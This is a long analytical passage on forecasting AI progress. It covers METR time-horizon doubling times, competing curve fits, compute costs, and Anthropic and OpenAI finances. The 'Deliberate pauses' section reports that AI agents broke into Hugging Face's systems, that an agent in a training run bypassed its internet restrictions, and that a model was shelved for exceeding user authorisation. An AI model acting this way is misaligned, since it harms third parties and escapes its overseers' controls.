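| Version | Trends page of November 2026 | Index before the November 2026 change of method | Standard harness |
| Method of estimation | Chip time, counted operations or benchmark scores | S-shaped curve for scores, then two straight lines | Direct test by the ARC Prize Foundation |
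| Error | 4x to 6x (90% interval) | Speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times (90% interval) | 99.9% with the other harness |
| Date | From 2020; largest run known in July 2026 was from July 2025 | December 2021 to December 2025 | 3 September 2026 |

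## The shape of the curve and the length of the record

Anyone who extends a series has to choose which results to fit and what kind of curve to use. Both choices matter for METR's time horizons, where METR and several critics have reached different answers from nearly the same data.

### How far back to look

In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods, each calculated on both its original suite of tasks and the enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The table also includes the 207-day doubling time from the first paper, and gives 95% intervals where METR published them.

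| Models fitted | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | Not calculated |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The last three rows end with the same models but start at different dates. Enlarging the suite left the doubling time for the full record at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but it shortened the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth. A shorter period contains fewer doublings, so a change to one or two horizons has a larger effect on the slope of the line.

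New models can also change the slope of the trend. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. Five months later, METR's figure for the two years together was 109 days on the original task suite, shorter than either. The methods may have differed a little, but the main change was the addition of a few strong models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 289 minutes.

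Later estimates of the doubling time, such as those of the AI Futures forecasters, are mostly about four months. METR (2026) estimated that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the first paper, which works out to a doubling every 106 days. Newsroom America reports that METR's "original plot" showed a doubling every four months, although the headline figure in the original paper was seven months. Both figures come from the same series, and a reader who sees either one without dates cannot tell which period it describes.

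### When a month of work arrives

METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, would take log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, more doublings.

| Doubling time | Days for 3.8 doublings | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 | January 2027 |
| 122 days (4 months) | 463 | May 2027 |
| 131 days | 498 | June 2027 |
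| 207 days | 786 | April 2028 |

The doubling times of 89, 131 and 207 days all predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026. The correction lowered strong models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but tended to raise those of weak models, which makes the trend less steep (METR, 2026). If the newest horizon in a period of six doublings falls by the full 20% and the oldest stays the same, the period contains about a third of a doubling less, and the 89-day doubling time becomes about 94 days. Opus 4.6's 12 hours is a corrected figure, so the table combines a corrected starting point with uncorrected rates. At the fastest rate, this mismatch shifts the projected date by about three weeks.

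The starting point is a bigger problem, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A start at 5 hours moves the 89-day and 207-day dates to May 2027 and December 2028. A start at 66 hours moves them to June and November 2026, both of which have passed. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact, and quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

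The projected date also depends on when someone makes the projection. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when the series covered a little over six years, projected a time horizon of 167 hours, or about a month of work, by the end of 2027 if the doubling time is four months and by the end of 2029 if it is seven. Starting from Opus 4.6, the same doubling times give May 2027 and April 2028, because the best model had moved above both lines. The essay advises against extending either line much past a month of work, because by then AI may be speeding up AI research and growth in compute may be slowing.

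Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which is a reason to distrust the fastest rate. The best models crossed that range during 2023 and 2024, so the period since 2024 begins partway through it, and some of the speed may come from there. A rough check is to use only horizons longer than 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a little over eleven months later, a doubling every 97 days. The range from 2 to 30 minutes therefore does not explain most of the speed. But this check rests on two models, and if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5 hours, the same calculation would give 149 days.

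### An S-curve with its bend in the past

All these dates assume exponential growth, and Kwa and colleagues' fitted line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. METR reports on its tracker that, for models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a linear curve or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the data support a plateau about equally well. They took the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid:

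h(d) = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is a model's release date, σ is the function METR uses for success rates, which rises from 0 to 1, and γ is the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues had tried such a curve and found that its inflection, the point where growth in hours per year starts to fall, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error, the average squared gap between fitted and measured horizons, was 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Numbers of this size only fit horizons measured in minutes, and if that is the unit, the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes.

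Their second model explains why growth could look exponential and still be about to stop:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size and training data. "Reasoning" is the extra ability it gets from training to work through problems at length, and is zero for models without that training. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The fitted model's horizons were about the same as those of METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off.

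Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves, with their inflections spread out in time, grows exponentially at first and flattens at the end. The product's growth rate is the sum of the curves' growth rates, so the line on a logarithmic chart becomes less steep as each curve levels off. Growth keeps its pace only if new technologies join the product. On this view, extending METR's line assumes another advance as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

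### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The comparison of 27 with 340 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same models they had used to fit it. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, so the S-curve could match those models more easily.

The scale used to measure errors matters more. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues compared the curves on errors in plain minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes on the original suite, a 20% miss is 35 minutes, or about 1,200 once squared. For GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, it is 1.1 minutes, or about 1.2 once squared. The newest few models therefore determine the result of the comparison.

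An S-curve can do well on this test while fitting the early record badly. For example, an S-curve that has its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 210 minutes, and that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about four seconds. That is too low by a factor of about 80, but it adds only 2 to the mean squared error.

The paper's other results support the same conclusion. One version of the second model lets both parts grow exponentially. It becomes METR's exponential when the reasoning part is set to zero, so it would have fitted at least as well as METR's curve if both had been fitted to the same measure. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve. The scores mostly reflect what each curve was fitted to, and the single S-curve was the only one fitted directly to the measure Ge and colleagues used to compare them all. They acknowledge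 that the comparison "is not fair" and say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

METR's reply has a gap too, because it doesn't show that there is no ceiling. METR calls an S-curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. It also notes that when the data cover only the left side of such a curve, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, including the one in Ge and colleagues' first model.

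### Testing the ceiling

An S-curve of this kind has a ceiling, and a later model with a horizon above it would contradict the curve. At the inflection σ equals one half, so the ceiling is twice the horizon at that date. On the original suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. A curve with its inflection between those two values in June has a ceiling of roughly 190 to 220 minutes.

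On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.5 to its tracker with a horizon of 289 minutes, which was above the curve's ceiling. The interval started at 110 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve. Opus 4.6 was much stronger evidence against it, because its horizon of 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling and even the bottom of its interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, more than four times the ceiling.

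The later models were tested on the newer suite, which raised recent models' estimated horizons by up to 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by 55% puts it between five and six hours, still about half of Opus 4.6's estimate, so the S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 was wrong.

The later models also exceed the seven-month exponential. Kwa and colleagues' line reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, so six doublings of 207 days earlier, in February 2026, it is at about 2.6 hours. Opus 4.6's estimate is more than four times as long, and again the whole interval lies above the prediction. Ge and colleagues' second model, which tracked METR's exponential until July, was too low for the same reason. Ben can still defend 207 days as the right average over many years, but he needs a reason to expect slower growth from now on.

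This evidence does not rule out an S-curve with a later inflection, because anyone can refit the curve each time a new record appears. The claim becomes testable when it specifies a ceiling. If horizons level off before they reach a month of work (167 hours), the inflection must come at half the ceiling, below 84 hours, which is less than three doublings above Opus 4.6. An S-curve's doubling time at the inflection is twice what it was at the start, so doublings should take noticeably longer well before the horizon reaches 84 hours.

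METR's latest results show little sign of progress flattening on tasks a computer can check. The exponential gains that Newsroom America reported in November came several months after the second model had predicted a plateau. Progress could still be flattening on work that nobody can score automatically, such as the OpenAI research tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

### Faster than exponential

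The doubling times in the first table shorten as the period gets more recent. On a logarithmic chart, either a curve that bends upwards or a straight line that became steeper once, in 2024, would produce that pattern. The two lead to very different projections, as they do for Epoch's index.

The simplest model of continuing acceleration makes each doubling a fixed fraction shorter than the last. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, with a first doubling of 131 days and each later one 10% shorter, the horizon reaches 167 hours in April 2027, only two months earlier than at a constant 131 days. It reaches a working year, 2,000 hours, in January 2028 instead of September 2028. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 131/0.1 = 1,310 days, so the horizon in this model becomes infinite in September 2029.

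An infinite time horizon means only that a model would succeed at half of the tasks of any length, not that it would be infinitely intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that time horizons can go to infinity "without bringing other measures of intelligence along with them", and considers them probably the wrong tool for studying explosive growth. The paper also distinguishes two kinds of growth that people often confuse. Growth is faster than exponential when a quantity's rate of increase rises more than proportionally with the quantity itself. Such growth can continue for ever without reaching infinity on any date, as when a quantity's logarithm grows exponentially. Reaching infinity on a finite date also requires the rounds of the feedback loop to shorten towards zero quickly enough. The paper considers faster-than-exponential growth that doesn't reach infinity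 on a finite date much more likely.

An early forecast of continuing acceleration, in *AI 2027*, failed its first test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August 2025 that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes. Someone replied that the *AI 2027* line reached four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would get there in time. None did, since Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes the following February. As with the S-curve of Ge and colleagues, the failure rules out one particular line but does not rule out the general shape.

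More recent evidence is mixed. If the faster growth that METR found at Anthropic is a second step up, after the one in 2024, a curve that keeps bending becomes more plausible. But The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has not released the models behind this finding, so outsiders can't check the result. Epoch's index, which covers many developers, also shows no second step.

### Curves the data cannot separate

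Jonas Moss tested the shapes against one another more evenly than Ge and colleagues did. Moss jointly estimated the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend over time from METR's record of passes and failures, instead of fitting curves to finished horizons. Moss tried four shapes for the trend: a straight line, which makes horizons grow exponentially, two curves that turned out to bend upwards, and one that levelled off.

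All four curves fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by no more than about six points, and their average errors were nearly identical. But the levelling curve almost never reached a month of work, while the others were certain to reach it eventually. Moss concluded that the forecast depends mainly on what the analyst already believed about the curve's shape. Some forecasters have linked a horizon of 125 years at 80% success to fully automated coding. An equal mix of the two upward-bending curves gave an average date of about April 2031 for reaching that horizon, and the straight line gave a date roughly 1.7 years later.

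Extending the record back to GPT-2 did not make the curves easier to tell apart. One of the METR method's main authors had guessed that some of them would fit badly on the longer record, but when Moss added the older models, the curves' scores moved even closer together, with gaps of about three points. The older models also added a visible kink to the trend that none of the four smooth curves could follow, and Moss did not try a line with a break in it. The newest model in Moss's data was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may since have weakened the case for the levelling curve.

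How we describe these shapes also depends on the unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which every step means the same amount of improvement. The June 2025 inflection appears only on a linear axis in hours. On a logarithmic axis, an S-curve has no inflection and bends downwards from the start. People who argue about whether the curve will bend should therefore say which axis they mean, though the choice doesn't affect the date on which a horizon reaches 167 hours.

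One way to avoid a dispute over which period to use is to make a narrower claim. A 2026 study of AI prices by Zhu found that whether the trend for a task is up or down depends on the period chosen, and it makes a claim only about the gap between two rates. This works when changing the period shifts both rates by about the same amount. Suppose one price falls by 10% a year and another by 30%, and in a different period the first rises by 5% and the second falls by 15%. The first price changes direction, but the gap is 20 percentage points in both periods.

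Ana and Ben could try the same thing with METR's doubling times. They disagree about whether 89 or 207 days will hold, but they could both accept that horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole record. That ratio is 1.8 on the original suite and 2.2 on the newer one, so it varies less than the doubling times do between periods. It can't give them a date for month-long tasks, because the date depends on which pace continues.

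## The assumption that investment and revenue keep growing

Whether Ana's pace or Ben's continues depends partly on money, which a chart of training compute doesn't show because it measures operations, not dollars.

### From compute to dollars

The compute in a developer's largest training run is the product of three quantities:

training compute = total spending on compute × share spent on that run × FLOP per dollar

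Their yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. Suppose compute grows 5x a year, the share stays the same, and a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year. Spending must then grow about 3.8x a year (5 / 1.3). Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model used the 30% rate as an example of fast hardware improvement. That model calculates FLOP per dollar by multiplying a chip's speed by its useful life and dividing by its price.

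If a developer's largest training run costs $500 million in 2026 and compute grows 5x per year, its largest run in 2030 will use 625 times as much compute. The cost of that run depends on how fast hardware improves.

| Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar | Yearly growth in spending | Cost of the run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0x | $313 billion |
| 20% | 4.2x | $151 billion |
| 30% | 3.8x | $109 billion |
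| 50% | 3.3x | $62 billion |

The growth rate of compute matters even more. With a 30% gain in hardware, the run would cost $45 billion if compute grew 4x a year and $227 billion if it grew 6x. Epoch's interval for past growth includes both rates.

The $109 billion covers only the share of the chips' value that the run uses up. If the run takes three months and the chips last three years, it uses a twelfth of their value, so somebody has to own about $1.3 trillion worth of chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital expenditure of $720 to $740 billion for 2026, which includes buildings and other capital purchases as well as chips.

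A developer can also raise the share of its budget that goes to the largest run. In one calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that training takes a tenth of a developer's research compute and experiments take the rest. A $500 million run then implies a research budget of $5 billion, which would have to reach $1.1 trillion by 2030. If half the research compute went to the run, $219 billion would be enough. But a developer can only make this shift once, and if spending grows 3.8x a year, a fivefold rise in the share replaces about fourteen months of growth.

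Epoch AI's cap on spending implies a range of dates for the end of the trend. The cap ranges from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, which Epoch put at $117 trillion in 2023 and expected to grow by 1.9% a year. If the $500 million run takes place in mid-2026 and spending grows 3.8x a year, the cost passes the lower limit, about $18 billion, in early 2029 and the upper limit, about $2 trillion, in late 2032. The limits are far apart, but the dates differ by only three and a half years. So people who disagree widely about how much the world would spend on a training run should agree that growth at this rate ends within about six years.

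### Revenue, outside capital and spending

Developers pay for compute with revenue, with money from investors, or by signing long contracts with cloud companies, which build the data centres and collect payment later. The cloud companies pay for construction from their profits and, increasingly, by borrowing.

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. US rules require an auditor to check the full-year accounts in a prospectus, but not the part-year ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) lists the main figures, and BOL News' *Anthropic IPO* adds the third-quarter figures.

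OpenAI does not publish its accounts. Most figures on its finances come from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal or The Information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) draw on those outlets' reports. Fitzgerald adds up the figures that the cloud companies report each quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate for 2027.

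| Figure | Amount | Standing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited | Financial Express |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company-stated | Financial Express |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company-stated | BOL News |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, 31 October | $81 billion | Company-stated | BOL News |
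| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed source | The Straits Times |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's expected cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources | CNA |
| OpenAI's money on its balance sheet, end of September | Over $130 billion | Company-stated | Hindustan Times |
| Capital expenditure of the four cloud companies, third quarter | Over $210 billion | Company-stated | Fitzgerald |
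| Capital expenditure of large cloud companies, 2027 | Up to $1,163 billion | Bank's estimate, second-hand | LaC News24 |

Annualised revenue projects a company's recent revenue over a full year. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the $81 billion and $50 billion figures are only roughly comparable.

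Unnamed sources can also disagree. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. A source later told Reuters that the September figure was $50 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. An extrapolation from Mills's figure would therefore have started about 40% too high, or about right if the two reports defined revenue differently.

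Even figures from a company's filing can be misread. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Most of that loss, $72.4 billion, is a non-cash charge, recorded because Anthropic's rising valuation increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributes the loss largely to the cost of computing power, but the company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, and its operating loss was $0.7 billion.

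Outside capital is still much larger than the losses. Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June, and in November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports plans for a further $26 billion in private sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of these buyers also sell Anthropic computing power or chips, so part of the money will return to them as revenue.

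The cloud companies' spending has grown fast, but more slowly than the compute trend requires. Fitzgerald notes that spending in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 84% of the 2024 total, so the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. To reach $730 billion in 2026, their spending would have to grow 1.7x a year. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance leaves about $205 to $225 billion for the last quarter, roughly the same as the quarter before. Growth may resume, since CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as expecting "meaningfully more" spending in 2027. Bank of America's upper figure for that year would be about 1.6 times the four companies' 2026 plans.

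### Whether revenue will support the growth

Optimists can point out that Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than its costs. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing capacity was about four times as high. Its operating loss fell from 184% of revenue to 4%. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September.

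Demand for computing is strong too. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% in the third quarter, and in Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026) Jassy says that well over half of the cloud business's AI revenue already comes from inference, or running finished models for customers. That income doesn't depend on another round of training. Jassy has an obvious interest in making this claim about inference, but the revenue itself is in Amazon's accounts.

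Anthropic's commitments look less daunting against this growth. Business Today reports that the company must pay more than $70 billion for compute over the next twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030, with another $450 billion due by 2045. In the first half of 2026, compute cost 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, paying $450 billion for compute would take about $820 billion of revenue, or roughly $205 billion a year for four years. That is two and a half times October's annualised revenue, and the company's revenue has more than tripled every year since 2023.

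The pessimistic case is that growth is already slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, when the company returned to an operating loss. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that growth could decline. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as at the end of September, and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. Yet CNA reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, more than twice its annualised revenue at the end of November.

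OpenAI's projected spending on compute by 2030 has reportedly risen from $600 billion to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*) reports a higher total of $856 billion from a July presentation to investors, along with a projected cash burn of $278 billion. If the $856 billion and the $278 billion cover the same years, customers would have to pay for at least $578 billion of the compute, as well as for staff and everything else.

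Investors may be less willing to fill the gap than in the summer. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's share sale, and OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. In the year to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America expects the large cloud companies' cash flow to be negative $163 billion in 2027. Anthropic warned that its suppliers depend on borrowed money, so tighter credit could delay or reduce the capacity it has contracted for.

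Investors can lose confidence in one part of the AI supply chain while investing in another. Brad Gerstner, an early investor in Anthropic, told a conference that his firm had reduced its holdings in chip makers and data-centre builders but considered Anthropic's shares one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. By early December, those shares were 45% above their offer price, after briefly falling below it.

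These figures make further growth in 2027 likely, but they don't support growth of 3.8x a year until 2030. Money already raised covers Anthropic's commitments for about three years at next year's rate, and OpenAI's cash covers about three years of its expected losses. Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute in the third quarter, or $20 billion a year. The $70 billion due over the next twelve months is about 3.5 times that, which is close to the growth required to continue the compute trend. But if the $450 billion covers four years, the contracts imply growth of only about a third a year after the first year. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects it to need them, but it has not yet found the money to pay for them.

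### Spending depends on expected capability

Suppose Ana defends her doubling time of 89 days by saying that companies wouldn't commit hundreds of billions of dollars to compute unless AI were going to keep improving. Ben can answer that the companies are looking at the same charts. If they spend because those charts lead them to expect the trend to continue, their spending adds little evidence that it will.

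Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the compute used to build better models. The Wall Street Journal reports, for example, that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, in large part because its next model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut. Investors grew more worried about the company's finances in the same months. Mowshowitz similarly blames part of Anthropic's slower third quarter on models that people disliked, though he also mentions claims that customers use AI less in the summer.

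Some spending gives independent evidence of what current models are worth. A company that pays Anthropic $100,000 a year for help with programming has tried the product and found it useful, whatever it thinks about 2030. But its payments are little evidence of whether the next model will be much better. A commitment to buy computing power until 2045 depends much more on forecasts, as does a supplier's promise of support. Nvidia has made such a promise to OpenAI, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, reports that the amount fell from $250 billion to under $120 billion.

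The link between spending and capability also changes how to combine their probabilities. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that spending stays on trend and an 80% chance that capability does. If the two were independent, there would be a 64% chance that both stay on trend and a 4% chance that neither does. If capability instead has a 60% chance of falling off trend when spending does, those chances rise to 72% and 12%. Treating the two as independent therefore underestimates both outcomes.

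Epoch AI's 2023 model samples growth in spending and growth in algorithmic efficiency separately, so it can't represent investment falling after a disappointing AI model or rising after an impressive one. Epoch contrasted it with models that represent the economic processes behind the trends, and noted that simple extrapolations can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

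Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, asked in November 2025 what would happen to time horizons if the growth of compute slowed. Their model starts from two equations. The first is

Y = F(AC)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so AC is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a horizon. The second equation describes algorithmic progress:

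dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help. Because β is positive, each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If A grows slowly, this ratio rises and growth speeds up. If A grows quickly, the ratio falls and growth slows. It settles where the top and bottom grow equally fast:

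growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent rates A gets halfway to this steady path within months. All growth rates here are logarithmic, so the growth rate of effective compute is that of C plus that of A. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Then

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

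If training and experiments keep fixed shares of a developer's total research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting gives the main result:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Between 2019 and 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that requires a constant γ, which makes F a power law, Y ∝ (AC)^γ. If F remains a power law, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. With their estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, ten times as much research compute makes the horizon about 7.7 times as long. In Ana's projection, halving compute's growth rate would double the doubling time to 178 days and move the date for month-long tasks from February 2027 to May 2028, close to Ben's.

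Two quantities that both grow exponentially are always proportional on a logarithmic scale, whether or not one causes the other. Neither compute nor horizons changed its growth rate much between 2019 and 2025, so data from that period can't establish what happens to horizons when compute growth slows. The derivation's conclusion about a slowdown therefore rests on its two equations.

Whitfill and colleagues could test one part of it. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same algorithms, with the same slope for every family of models. They used two families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained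 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level.

The line flattened for the largest models, possibly in part because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest. When Whitfill and colleagues counted only the compute that an efficiently trained model would have needed for the same result, the share explained rose to 95%. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two model families and some flattening remains. The test also doesn't cover the second equation, which links experiments to better algorithms.

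The forecast divides past growth in time horizons by past growth in OpenAI's research compute, then multiplies the ratio by the compute growth that OpenAI planned. The plan, taken from a September 2025 news report, had compute growing at about the old rate until 2028, then more slowly. The forecast assumes that the 2029–30 rate continues afterwards and that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as before. Under these assumptions, AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Distant milestones slip further because more of the doublings leading to them fall in the slow years.

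If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are longer. In a version that assumes diminishing returns to compute, week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

The result depends on several assumptions besides the power law:

- Compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, and researchers do not. This rules out an AI that speeds up AI research without more compute. Adding human researchers, with numbers for OpenAI, changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.
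- The split between training and experiments stays roughly fixed, or the split is already close to the most productive one.
- OpenAI stands for the whole frontier. A rival that spends more would keep the best horizon growing even if OpenAI slowed down.
- OpenAI carries out its plan.

The last assumption has already changed. The headline of the September 2025 report put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion, and the July 2026 presentation put them at $856 billion, about 2.4 times as much. If research compute in 2030 were also 2.4 times as high, the horizon that year would be about 2.2 times as long, a little more than one extra doubling. In the original forecast, the horizon takes roughly three years to grow from a week to a month, or about a year and a half per doubling, so the larger plan would bring month-long tasks forward from 2033 to about 2031. This rough calculation assumes that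 OpenAI can pay for the plan.

Recent models suggest that both original dates are too late. Claude Opus 4.6 was more than two doublings above the seven-month trend in February 2026. The proportionality could still hold if research compute also grew faster. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Keeping the model would require evidence that Anthropic's compute for experiments grew faster than its compute for training runs. Otherwise, research labour, human or AI, matters more than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

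### Deliberate pauses

Most extrapolations assume that no developer will choose to leave available money unspent. Taken literally, this assumption failed in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

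A further pause followed in September, after an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what users authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

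The effect on a projected date depends on the kind of slowdown. A pause of fixed length delays every later milestone by the same amount, so two weeks without training can delay Ana's projected dates by at most two weeks. A slower pace delays distant milestones more than near ones. If all developers stopped for a year and then resumed at the old speed, Ana's date for year-long tasks would move from December 2027 to December 2028. If they instead continued at half the old speed, it would move to January 2030.

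Shelving a release has a different effect, because the developer still has the model and may use it, but METR's public chart shows nothing new. Anyone who fits a line to released models could mistake a delayed release for a slowdown in capability. In OpenAI's case the gap was short, since GPT-6.2 was on sale by the end of November.

Commercial pressure makes long pauses by a single company unlikely. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $1.3 billion a week on compute over the next twelve months, whether or not it is training a model. It could use idle chips to serve customers, but only if demand grew enough to use them.

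Safety problems can still slow spending indirectly. Business Today reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had delayed its share sale, a planned source of outside capital, to deal with safety concerns. A government could also impose a halt that no company would choose alone. Forecasters who want to keep the assumption could restate it as "no pause will stop the leading developers for more than three months before 2030". This version fits what happened in 2026, and a single long halt would refute it.

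## The assumption that chips, power and training data keep up

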